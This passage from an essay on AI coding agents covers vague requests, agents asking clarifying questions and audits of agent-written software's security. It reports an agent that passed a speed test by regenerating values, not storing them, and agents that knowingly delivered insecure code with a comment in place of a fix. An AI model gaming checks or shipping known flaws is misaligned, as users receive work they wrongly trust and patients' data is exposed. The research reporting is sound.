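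Success rates are lower on tasks that OpenAI's researchers give agents from their daily work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete such tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied widely by kind of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs a finished model for its users.

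Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work. At an 80% success rate, he calculates that those forecasts imply tasks 33 times as long as the ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the ones at Google. To make this comparison, he converts models' scores on a general index of ability into METR's time horizons, which adds some uncertainty. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved.

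Even so, differences in method probably don't explain all of a gap this large. Part of it may come from underspecified requests. If an agent builds the wrong thing and a colleague has to explain what was meant, OpenAI's measure doesn't count that as success without help. METR's tasks give an agent fewer chances to misunderstand the request. That would also explain why results on both measures can improve quickly while staying so far apart, though nobody seems to have separated misunderstandings from other failures in this data.

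The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to testing ordinary requests. It uses freelance projects that clients had paid for. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index appeared, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

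That is strong evidence that agents can now do much more with an ordinary client's instructions. It is weaker evidence about software, because many of the projects involve design, animation or architecture. A client's brief is also usually more detailed than the clinic manager's sentence, and judges who look at finished work can easily miss hidden faults.

The research organisation Epoch AI set a stricter standard by asking whether it would accept the work from one of its own employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch, and none met that standard.

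### Whether developers work faster

In 2025, METR published a randomised trial that seemed to show that AI slowed programmers down. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer when it was allowed. The trial used models from early 2025, before the changes that programmers say happened in November, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

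METR (2026) updated the study in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers about 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and AI was likely to help most with those tasks.

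If developers won't work without AI, researchers can't easily compare them with a group that has none. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) instead gave every participant AI and randomly assigned which model they used. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model. Those using the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot on a single task, and it compared only the two models, so it can't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

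That pilot also had a clear goal, which was to make a script run faster. Participants could measure the running time after each change to see whether it had improved. The clinic manager has no similar way to measure progress on the booking page. An agent could build the page in minutes, and the manager could then spend weeks discovering what it should have done. A fair trial of vague requests would have to include that time.

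### Programs made by people who can't program

Good figures on non-programmers are hard to find. Anthropic's Claude Code study examines about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026 to see whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. The sample is large, but it contains fewer than two sessions per person over about half a year. Anthropic also says that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so the sample probably covers only a small part of each person's use. Data like this can show who starts a program and perhaps how the session goes, but it can't easily show whether anyone still uses the program three months later.

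Even a count of abandoned programs would need careful interpretation. In February 2026, Willison had an agent build an application for showing slides the night before he gave a talk, and it would have done its job even if he had never opened it again after the talk. Patients depend on the clinic's booking page, however, and its faults may take months to appear. A survey that counted each as one application would be a poor measure of risk.

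Individual cases at least show what goes wrong. The reporter Chen's drafting assistant, for example, looked finished but couldn't draft anything. Willison and Ford got much more from short requests, but they already knew what a working application needs. Their experience is therefore a poor guide to what the clinic manager would get, and success stories from programmers probably make vague requests look safer than they are for everyone else.

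### What the figures say about "most software"

The published figures are most informative about the share of code that models write. At Google and Anthropic, models clearly write most new code. But most of a company's total code can still be old. If a company with 100 million lines of human-written code adds 10 million in a year, 75% of them AI-written, only about 7% of its total code is then AI-written. Old code matters far less at Anthropic, because an engineer working at 45 times the 2024 rate contributes as much in three months as in more than eleven years at the old rate. The published figures don't show whether models write most new code across the software industry.

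This evidence is less useful for estimating how many programs nobody reads. Google says that developers review its AI-written code, but that doesn't show how closely they read it. Some reviews are probably quick. Cherny said he had submitted 27 sets of changes in one day, which would have left him less than 18 minutes to read each one even if he had done nothing else for eight hours. And if most of the world's programs are small tools for a few users, the number that nobody reads depends mainly on non-programmers, whom nobody has counted well.

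The share of behaviour that nobody specified is harder still to estimate, though one figure from Anthropic is suggestive. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude was leading 26% of the company's work on developing models in August 2026, up from practically nothing in February. Anthropic defines leading as completing most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision. Claude was involved in about 90% of the work, often doing large pieces under close human direction.

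So even at a company where Claude writes over 90% of the code, people still closely direct most of the development work. A high-level prompt also isn't always underspecified. An agent at Anthropic can look at existing code, tests and documents that answer many questions the prompt leaves out, whereas the clinic manager's agent starts with one sentence.

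## What does the model do with everything the request leaves out?

When neither the request nor the surrounding project settles a question, a coding agent usually picks the most common option without asking. It often guesses right, but even a small program contains many such guesses, and some of the wrong ones are hard for a user to notice.

### How a model ends up with one program

An underspecified request narrows the possible programs to a set, and the model has to write one member of that set. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, give an exact definition for small functions. A request is ambiguous if it has two plausible readings, I and J, and there is some input x for which the readings require different outputs:

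F_I(x) ≠ F_J(x)

Here F_I(x) is the output that reading I requires for input x. For Lahiri's request to remove duplicates, the input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] separates the two readings, because one gives [1, 2, 3, 4] and the other gives [1, 3, 4]. Both readings give the same output for [1, 2, 3], so a user who tried only that list wouldn't find out which program the model had written.

A model continues the request with likely code and needn't list the possible readings or compare them first. In Lahiri's example, the typical answer is one line of Python, `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`, a common idiom that keeps the first copy of each item. Reinforcement learning can make some readings more likely, but only those that the checking program accepts. If nobody answers questions during training, a model also gains nothing by asking them, which may be partly why models ask so few.

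A user can override the habit with a *postcondition*, a statement that must be true of a function's output. Lahiri's requires the result to contain every number that occurs exactly once in the input, and no other numbers. The list [1, 2, 3, 4] fails, because 2 occurs twice in the input, and [1, 3, 4] passes. But [4, 3, 1] and [1, 1, 3, 4] also pass, so the postcondition still doesn't specify the order or prevent a program from repeating a number.

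*Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what steers a coding agent when several answers are acceptable. The researchers asked four agents to add a feature to a small web application and tested six pairs of equally correct options. In one pair, the feature could return a task's identifier as the number 1 or as the text "1". When the project contained no similar code, all four agents preferred the same option in each pair.

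The agents readily abandoned these preferences. When the researchers rewrote the existing features to use the other option and told the agents to follow the project's conventions, the agents did so in 359 of 360 trials. The effect depended on where the examples were. The agents followed them 96% of the time when they were in three files that handled the same kind of record, but only 4% of the time when the three files handled a neighbouring kind. A written rule could override the existing code. In a test with two agents and two of the pairs, the agents produced working code with the requested option in 59 of 60 trials when given a rule, 38 when given a code example without a rule, and none when given no guidance.

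An agent's default is therefore a weak preference, but nothing competes with it in the clinic manager's empty project. The default may also favour a company tied to the model's maker. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) used 20 programming tasks that needed an outside service, such as messaging or translation. It compared ten models whose makers had ties to a provider of such services with three models whose makers had none. Six of the ten chose the related provider significantly more often than the comparison models did, by up to 18.8 percentage points. When the models worked as agents, the largest gap was 39.2 points. The study doesn't establish why, and a company may simply train its models on more of its own documentation. Whatever the cause, a manager who has never thought about cloud providers could end up depending on one.

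### The arithmetic of unstated choices

Suppose a request leaves twelve choices open, each with two possible answers. It then allows 2^12 = 4,096 different programs. If the model guesses each choice as the user wants with probability 0.9, and the guesses are independent, the chance that all twelve are right is

0.9^12 ≈ 0.28

If the user first settles four of the choices by answering questions, eight guesses remain, and the chance rises to 0.9^8 ≈ 0.43. The user would have to settle eleven of the twelve to reach 90%. Without any questions, the model would have to be right about each choice 99.1% of the time to reach 90%.

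Which questions the user answers matters a great deal. Suppose the model gets eight of the choices right 99% of the time and the other four only 72% of the time, which still averages 90%. Without asking questions, it gets all twelve right about 25% of the time. Answers to questions about four of the easy choices raise that to only 26%, while answers about the four hard ones raise it to 92%.

Models seem to fill some gaps much less reliably than others. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements for three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They left each requirement out of some instructions and checked whether the model met it anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the model did so at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format, but 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain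 conditions, such as a warning about the weather. The models are old and weren't writing programs, so the exact figures don't carry over to current coding agents. The pattern may well carry over, since there are fewer examples of unusual conditions to learn from.

The guesses are not really independent, which can raise or lower the chance of a fully correct program. If a model either understands the request and gets all twelve choices right, or misunderstands it and gets them all wrong, that chance is 90%. At the other extreme, each choice could still be right 90% of the time, but with the errors spread out so that every version of the program contains at least one, which makes the chance zero.

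Some choices also depend on others. If the booking page has no patient accounts, nobody has to decide how patients reset their passwords, so there are fewer than 4,096 possible programs. An early guess can affect later ones. In the study by Catal and colleagues, some agents chose a service from the related provider in the first file they wrote, then used that provider again in later files that didn't need it. The model that did this most often did so in about 90% of the later files.

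Different models can also make the same guess, as Zhu and colleagues' four agents did in all six pairs. Those agents ran on models from only two companies, so they may be more alike than agents in general. Still, a second model's agreement with the first could be much less informative than it looks, because both may be following the same habit and neither was told what the clinic wants on that point.

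### Gaps the user can see and gaps that stay hidden

The arithmetic treats every wrong guess alike, but the manager will discover some of them within a minute and others perhaps never.

| What the request left out | What the manager sees when trying the page | What would reveal a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| How long an appointment lasts | The wrong slots | The first look at the page |
| Who can read the reason for a visit | Nothing unusual, because the manager may read everything | Logging in as a receptionist, or a complaint |
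| Whether deleting a patient erases the record | The patient disappears from the list either way | A search of the database |
| What happens when two patients want one slot at the same moment | Nothing, because one person is testing | Two patients in the waiting room |
| How to treat appointments on the night the clocks change | Nothing for months | A night-time booking on that date |

Trying the program is a good way to find gaps like the one in the first row. The other gaps concern access, deletion, timing and rare inputs, and they stay hidden because the page looks the same whatever the model guessed. A wrong guess about access can also create a security hole.

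Some omissions are hard to notice because the requirement seems too obvious to write down. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent assigned to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values under names and returns them on request. The agent's new program was six times faster and passed every test. But the test data was predictable, and the program regenerated the values instead of storing them. Nobody had written that a store must keep what its users put into it, and the researchers admit they hadn't thought to.

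Other requirements don't occur to anyone until something goes wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a company lets an agent handle refunds. After the agent pays out a four-figure sum, the company realises that a person should approve large refunds. Beforehand, it could not have answered a general question such as "Is anything missing?", but it could probably have answered "Should someone approve refunds above $1,000?"

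### Do models notice the gaps and ask?

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) deleted one to three details from programming problems that had complete descriptions. One example asks for "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. For A = 2 and B = 3, the answers are 25 and 7. The resulting 419 tasks contained 690 gaps, about 1.6 per task. The researchers told six models to ask a question if they saw an ambiguity and otherwise write the code. Another model judged whether each question matched a deleted detail and, if so, supplied the answer.

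Most of the models asked too few questions. GPT-5 averaged 0.7 per task and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 0.3. When a task had two gaps, even the best model asked about both only 8% of the time. All the models wrote correct programs less often than they did from the complete descriptions, by 8 to 20 percentage points. Extra reasoning before answering didn't make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at asking.

The models missed worrying kinds of gap. Three of the five models in this part of the analysis asked about every missing detail of numerical precision, although there were probably only a few of these. But three of the five, including two that caught every precision gap, never asked about the order of events or whether one action could interrupt another. Such details determine what happens when two patients press the button at the same time.

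Newer models have done only somewhat better on the same tasks. In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same choice between asking and writing code. GPT-5.5 asked for 15% of the missing details, Grok 4.5 for 16% and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 32%. About 59% of the questions GPT-5.5 did ask were useful, so its main fault was asking too few. The models ran at low reasoning effort, which may have held them back, though the earlier results suggest that more effort wouldn't have helped much.

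Models can also err in the other direction, seeing ambiguity in clear requests when asked about it. For *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang and colleagues used a model to rewrite 1,304 clear programming tasks in four ambiguous ways each. They then asked older models, released between 2023 and January 2025, whether each description was ambiguous. The models caught many of the ambiguous descriptions, but only about half of those they flagged were ambiguous. A model that flagged everything would have scored about the same.

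The same study is often cited for how much ambiguity damages code. Correct answers fell by about 7 percentage points on average, but GPT-4's fell by around 30 on one group of tasks. Ambiguity is probably not the cause of that larger fall. GPT-4 lost nearly the same amount for all four kinds of rewording, while other models mostly lost less than 10 points on those tasks, which suggests a problem with the set-up. Some fall is also unavoidable, because the tests accept only the original meaning and count every other reasonable reading as a failure.

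The best evidence on current models comes from *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 100 tasks built from real software jobs for which clients had paid at least $4,000. Some of the researchers work for the freelance marketplace Upwork. An agent received an incomplete request and could ask any number of questions of a simulated client, a model with access to the complete requirements. It then had to build the software without further help, and it succeeded only if the software passed every test.

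| Model | No questions | After asking questions | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 67% | Not tested |

GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models. The gain from asking is very large, but the first column probably exaggerates how badly an agent does without asking questions. The tests relied on a particular way of starting each program and on particular input and output formats, which an agent that couldn't ask had little chance of guessing. A human client might have accepted some of the programs that failed.

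The last two columns are easier to interpret. Asking questions closed about 62% of the gap between how GPT-5.6 Luna performed knowing only the request and how it performed knowing everything. The rest of the gap came from questions it didn't ask or answers it didn't use properly. When Li and colleagues later quizzed the nine models on requirements the client had fully explained, the models got 3% to 6% of them wrong.

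An agent can handle each requirement fairly well and still fail many of the jobs. In these results, when a model could explain a requirement correctly, its code met that requirement 86% to 91% of the time. The jobs had about five requirements each. If an agent meets each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all five about 59% of the time (0.9^5).

The simulated client was more patient than most real ones and always knew the answer. A real clinic manager would tire of questions and might not understand one about database transactions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask only questions that the user can answer and whose answers affect the result. In tests that also used simulated users, it did as well as GPT-5 on incomplete programming tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

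### Asking with examples

People often find it easier to judge an example than to answer an abstract question. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a method called TiCoder on this idea. A model writes a number of candidate programs for the same request, along with a number of tests. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and looks for tests on which the candidates disagree. It scores each test by

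min(passes, failures) / max(passes, failures)

and shows the user the test with the highest score. The user says whether the test is right, and TiCoder discards the candidates that disagree with the answer. Then it can repeat the process with those that remain.

Suppose there are five candidate programs for removing duplicates from a list. Three keep one copy of each number, and two drop every number that repeats. A test that [1, 2, 3] should give [1, 2, 3] scores 0, because all five pass. A test that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should give [1, 3, 4] scores 2/3, because two pass and three fail. If the user approves the second test, two candidates are left. An even split halves the candidates whichever way the user answers, so in the best case twelve answers would be enough to find one program among 4,096.

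In a study of TiCoder, 15 people each did three small tasks with three different assistants. In each task, they had to decide which of up to five programs was correct, if any. Without TiCoder, they were right 40% of the time. When TiCoder first asked them to approve or reject two tests, they were right 84% of the time. They also reported less mental effort and didn't take significantly longer. When they had to supply the correct output themselves, they were right 64% of the time, but with so few people, the difference from 40% could be due to chance.

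The study is encouraging but small, and the researchers were testing their own method. Lahiri, one of them, later described the participants as professional developers, though most were academics. The tasks were single functions of a few lines, and the researchers chose tests they knew would eliminate at least one wrong program. They explained clearly what each function should do. So the study measured whether people could recognise a program that did what they wanted, and it is weaker evidence about people who hadn't decided what they wanted.

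Users can also give wrong answers. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] is 0. Everyone who saw a test with that answer approved it, but half of those who had to work out the answer themselves said 3. TiCoder discards programs that contradict the user's answer, so an error like that eliminates every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting users skip questions they aren't sure about.

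Another weakness of TiCoder, which matters more for large requests, is that it can only ask about a choice if the candidates differ on it. If every candidate lets receptionists read the reason for a visit, no test will separate them, and the manager will never learn that there was a choice. Zhu and colleagues' finding that agents share their defaults suggests this could happen often.

CONTRA, the method in the later study by Fang and colleagues, partly avoids this problem. It first lists possible questions and writes two plausible answers to each. It then has the model write three programs for each answer, runs all six on the same inputs, and keeps the question only if the two groups behave differently. Because the model has to build the less usual version too, CONTRA can detect a choice even when the model would otherwise make it the same way every time. With CONTRA, GPT-5.5 asked for 37%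 of the missing details instead of 15%, and half of its questions were useful. It still missed most of the details, and CONTRA can test only the questions on its initial list.

### The case for starting vague

Many developers would say that the model should build a first version before questioning the user, because people discover what they want by using one. Krentsel and colleagues argue that much of what people want is tacit, meaning they can judge a particular result more easily than they can state the rule behind their judgment.

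The software industry reached a similar conclusion before AI. *Why Software Requirements Get Easier in an AI Economy* recounts how teams once followed a "waterfall" approach, revising written requirements many times before anyone began to program. Even experts found it hard to list every situation that mattered, and the users who knew those situations weren't trained to describe them systematically. Waterfall gave way to "agile" methods, in which developers produce a working program early so that users can give better-informed feedback.

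AI strengthens the argument, because a first version that once took weeks may now take minutes. If the manager can look at three different booking pages before lunch, it makes little sense to spend the morning describing one. Some of what people write down is also unnecessary. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang and colleagues took requirements from instructions developers were already using and found that models reliably met 65% of them without being told. Adding requirements could even do harm, because those older models followed each one less well as the list grew.

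Among the freelance jobs in Li and colleagues' study, in conversations where clients added requirements after their first request, about 69% of the additions came in the first quarter of the conversation. Early questions might have caught many of those. Clients may have needed to see the work to discover some of the 31% that came later.

*Why Software Requirements Get Easier in an AI Economy* also predicts that the problem will shrink, because programs instead of people will request most new software. A program already has an exact meaning, so it could pass on part of its own specification to the program it needs. This may work where the requesting program has a good specification. But the essay concedes that it is hard to read a specification from systems based on deep learning, which include today's coding agents, and that people's requests will stay as difficult as ever, so it offers little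 to the clinic.

Revising drafts does little to fix hidden gaps, because a draft can look good without showing what happens when two patients book at once. It is probably sensible to leave the layout vague but ask early about access, deletion and anything else whose problems wouldn't show in a demonstration.

An agent that later adds a feature to the booking page will also tend to copy the choices in the first version, including guesses that nobody noticed. Changing to a newer model brings the opposite risk, that behaviour nobody specified will change. Yang and colleagues found that unwritten requirements were almost twice as likely as written ones to be met much less reliably after the model changed. An agent that regenerates the page next year could therefore drop behaviour that its users rely on.

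Both problems are smaller if users write down each decision when they discover it. In four open-source projects, Zhu and colleagues added a rule to the instruction file that an agent reads when it starts work. Without the rule, none of 120 trials produced working code that departed from the project's habits in the way they wanted; with it, 117 did. A manager who started with one sentence and recorded every correction in such a file would, after some months, have a fairly detailed specification of the booking page, but only of the parts where somebody had noticed a mistake.

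## How often does the software turn out wrong or insecure?

Coding agents now usually write software that works when the request describes a feature clearly, but they are much worse at making it secure. On tasks built around known security flaws, even the best agents of 2026 left the flaw in roughly half or more of the programs that worked. In an audit of 200 live applications that agents had written almost entirely by themselves, 91% had at least one flaw an attacker could use. Few studies fairly compare agents' software with what people write, and their results disagree, so it is hard to say how much worse the agents' software is.

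### Why security suffers most from a vague request

The clinic manager's one-sentence request was for software that lets a patient pick a doctor and a time and get an email. Security is mostly about what the software must prevent, such as a stranger reading or cancelling someone's appointment. Few people ask for this because it seems too obvious to mention.

Suppose the page shows each booking at a web address that ends in the booking's number, such as 1041. The patient who made booking 1041 opens the address and sees the right appointment, so the feature works. But unless the page checks who is asking, anyone who changes the number to 1042 can read the next patient's medical complaint. A tester can show that patients can see their bookings with one successful try, but to show that strangers can't see them, the tester would have to rule out every request that anyone could send.

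Leaving out a check can also make the software look better. An agent that edits the page until a trial booking goes through will finish sooner if the booking has fewer checks to pass.

Even a good set of tests can miss some flaws. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) gives an example from the compiler for the Vyper programming language. When a program rebuilds a list from its own items, the compiled code has to copy the items before it records the new length. If it records the length first, every ordinary test still passes, but an attacker can make the program write data outside the list.

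### An audit of 200 live applications

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) looked for flaws in software already online. They found 74,800 projects on GitHub with traces left by two tools, Claude Code and Lovable. After removing tutorials, trivial projects and very large ones, they kept those in which an agent had made the first recorded change and at least 90% of all changes and lines of code. That left 9,041 applications, with a median length of about 8,250 lines. Half went from first change to last in less than nine days.

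Nearly all were web applications, and 984 of these had a working public address. The researchers picked 200 at random and had two coding agents audit each one twice, with different security instructions. The audits produced 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates. Another agent then traced whether an attacker's input could reach each weak point, and tried to build a harmless probe for the live site. Two researchers checked the remaining reports and counted a flaw only if both considered it exploitable.

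The researchers found 1,186 flaws in 182 of the 200 applications. The median affected application had six, and the researchers rated about two-thirds of the flaws high or critical. The most common kind, in 64% of the applications, was broken access control, which lets people see or do things they shouldn't. Injection, in which a program treats a visitor's text as commands, affected 54%. One application, a platform for a healthcare provider, exposed a large amount of customer information and had another flaw that gave an attacker full control of its server.

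The method seems careful, since two outside researchers audited 20 of the applications and found nothing it had missed. The main weakness is that nobody applied the same method to human-written applications, where four thorough audits would surely find plenty of flaws too. The sample also contains only open-source projects, and some of their owners may have read the code. So the 91% figure measures how exposed these applications are, but not how much of that is due to AI.

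Deng and colleagues also worked out how each flaw had got in.

| How the flaw got in | Flaws | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody stated a necessary security rule | 658 | A page displays text from outside without making it harmless first |
| The agent designed for a demonstration | 174 | The browser stores login tokens in a form anyone can decode |
| The agent protected one part and missed others | 110 | A new key check doesn't cover 11 older functions |
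| A repair weakened a check | 100 | A login with a fixed password gets around an error |
| The agent left a step to the user | 72 | The owner publishes a backup of user data along with the code |
| The agent never finished temporary code | 50 | The login doesn't check the password |
| The agent invented a technical detail | 13 | The program calls an encryption function that doesn't exist |
| The instructions were insecure | 9 | A project guide says to hide a secret key by shifting its letters |

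More than half of the flaws came from rules that nobody had stated, as one would expect if vague requests were the main problem. But the researchers worked from the code and its history, and could see a user's instructions only where the project had kept them, so some of the 658 may be things that users asked for. Many of the other flaws, such as the unfinished login, have little to do with how vague the request was.

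### Would a better request have helped?

Deng and colleagues took 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state just before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. They did this three times per flaw in each of eight set-ups, for a total of 1,680 runs, and checked by hand whether the flaw came back. In the baseline set-up, GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range model, received a short request in a non-expert's words. The other seven set-ups each changed one thing from the baseline.

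| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw came back (of 210) |
|---|---|
| None | 54 (25.7%) |
| Ask for code that is ready for production | 23 (11.0%) |
| Give the agent a set of security instructions | 25 (11.9%) |
| Ask for well-structured code | 48 (22.9%) |
| Ask the agent to review its changes | 50 (23.8%) |
| Use a stronger model | 55 (26.2%) |
| Use a weaker model | 83 (39.5%) |
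| Write a detailed request with technical instructions | 96 (45.7%) |

Asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate. It worked especially well on flaws that came from unstated rules, which fell from 24.2% to 6.1%, perhaps because the phrase makes it clear that strangers will use the program. Flaws that came from insecure instructions rose from 8.3% to 25.0%, but that is a change from one run in twelve to three in twelve, on just four flaws, and could easily be chance. A general phrase may well fail to overrule a specific bad instruction, but this result is too small to establish that.

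The detailed request nearly doubled the rate. The researchers concluded from the agents' logs that the agents had followed the technical instructions more literally and relied less on their own judgment about security. The extra detail covered how to build the feature and didn't mention the relevant security rule. A longer request therefore isn't necessarily safer, and users who copy in technical instructions they don't understand may do worse than those who write one plain sentence.

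In 90 of the 434 runs in which a flaw came back (20.7%), the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk but still delivered the insecure code. Often it added a warning or a comment instead of fixing the problem. A clinic manager who never opens the code won't see a comment that a programmer might act on. Results also varied between three identical runs for 22% of the combinations of flaw and set-up, so the same request could produce a safe page today and an unsafe one tomorrow.

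### Code that works but isn't secure

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how often agents' code works with how often it is secure, using a set of 186 tasks called SusVibes. The researchers started from more than 20,000 recorded repairs of security flaws in open-source projects. For each suitable repair, they took the version of the project before it, deleted the flawed feature, and had a model write a request that described only what the feature should do. An agent then wrote the feature. One set of tests checked whether it worked, and another, mostly taken from the original repair, checked whether it was secure. To validate the tests, the researchers required the old flawed code to pass the first set and fail the second, and the repaired code to pass both.

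The agent that most often wrote working code used Claude Sonnet 4. Its code worked for 57% of the tasks, but was both working and secure for only 11.8%. One task asked for a function that checks passwords in Django, a popular toolkit for websites. If an account had no usable password, the agent's version returned an answer at once. The safe version runs a dummy password check anyway, so that every answer takes about the same time. Without that delay, an attacker can use the response times to find out which usernames exist.

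The researchers chose the SusVibes tasks because human developers had got every one of them wrong at first. The results therefore show how agents do where mistakes are likely, not how often ordinary code has flaws. They also can't show that people do better.

Newer agents score much higher. Endor Labs, which sells security tools, tests them on an extended version of SusVibes. The scores below come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and, for the last three rows, from Haynes.

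| Model | Tested | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | February 2026 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5 | By September 2026 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | By September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

The share of working code that was also secure tripled in about seven months, though some of that may come from differences in the software around each model. Endor Labs also tells every agent to follow good security practice, which most people wouldn't think to do. Compagna (2026) explains in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* that the scores leave out fixes a model seems to have memorised, which can happen because the original fixes are public. With those included, Opus 5 would have scored 46.4% instead of 32.4%.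 The lower figure is more useful because an ordinary user's program has no published fix to remember.

A precise description of a feature does not ensure that the code will be secure. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested this with requests that described function in detail but did not mention security. Even for the smallest tasks, the description ran to about 250 lines. The benchmark used 150 real flaws in seven programming languages and requested each feature at three sizes, from a single function to a large part of a project. Six agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and was secure for 25.1%.

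The agents did best on memory errors, such as writing past the end of a list, and avoided them in working code 34% of the time. On flaws that expose information to the wrong people, they succeeded in one of 144 attempts. A careful programmer checks the length of a list without being asked, but can't know which data to withhold until someone decides. The clinic's question about who may read the reason for a visit requires such a decision. The near-zero success rate may also mean that some tests required a choice nobody could have inferred from the description.

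The researchers then added one sentence asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's secure score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two other models gained about 16 points each, with almost no loss of function. A fourth model gained only one point. The added sentence did little to prevent the code from exposing information.

Training can also help. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that a weaker agent was less than half as likely as a stronger one to plan and test for the hidden security rule in a task. They trained a fairly small open model on examples of planning for security, writing secure code and testing it. They then gave one copy of the model hints about the likely flaw and trained another copy to respond similarly without them. On 78 SusVibes tasks with kinds of flaw that were absent from the training data, the model's secure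 solutions rose from 6 (7.69%) to 15 (19.23%). Much of that gain came from writing working code more often, since working solutions rose from 16 to 30, but the share of working code that was secure also rose, from 38% to 50%.

The most widely quoted figure suggests that AI-generated code is not getting more secure. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Veracode tested more than 100 models at four points over a year, without asking them for secure code. Nearly all of the code compiled, but on average only 56% passed the security check, compared with 55% at the start. Veracode sells tools for finding flaws in code, so it benefits from alarming results. For the 2025 edition of its report, Veracode had the models complete 80 short pieces of code, each of which could be finished safely or unsafely, and checked the results with its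 own scanner.

The 44% is a failure rate in places where a particular mistake is easy to make, so it can't support Constantin's claim that AI leaves a security hole in nearly half of its code. The average also covers more than 100 models, including many that few people would now choose, which may be why it stayed flat while the best agents improved on SusVibes. Still, the flat average suggests that models in general don't write more secure code just because they get better at writing code that runs.

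### Two leaks

In March 2025, Matt Palmer, an employee of the coding company Replit, examined a website that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal pages. Its owner had built it with Lovable, a competitor of Replit. Sites like this one stored their data with a database service called Supabase, and a visitor's browser requested it directly from the database. This is safe only if the database has rules, known as row-level security, about which rows each visitor may read or change. Palmer altered a request from his browser and received other people's records.

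He and a colleague then scanned 1,645 sites made with Lovable and found the same kind of hole in 170 of them. Semafor reported in May 2025 that these sites exposed names, email addresses, financial information and secret keys for other services. The official record of the flaw, CVE-2025-48757, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10, as Deng and colleagues note. Lovable disputed the record, saying its customers were responsible for protecting their data. It had added a security scan by then, but according to Palmer the scan checked only whether a site had access rules, not whether they worked.

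Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post messages to each other, launched in late January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he hadn't written a single line of its code. Within days, researchers at the security company Wiz found a key to the site's Supabase database in the code sent to every visitor's browser. Such keys can normally be public, because row-level security rules are supposed to limit what anyone can do with them. Moltbook had no such rules, so the key gave access to the whole database.

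Wiz reported that anyone could read about 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents, some of which contained keys for other services. With a token, an attacker could have taken over an agent's account. Visitors could also change posts, which agents across the network would then have read. After Wiz told Schlicht, the site fixed the flaw within hours. It took several rounds of repairs because the first ones missed some tables and still let visitors edit posts.

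In both cases the site worked as its owner wanted. Nobody had specified who should be able to read the data, and the owner had no reason to check whether a stranger could. Both leaks became public because researchers looked for them. Attackers who find such a hole have no reason to announce it, so the number of known incidents is a poor guide to the total.

### The same mistake in many programs

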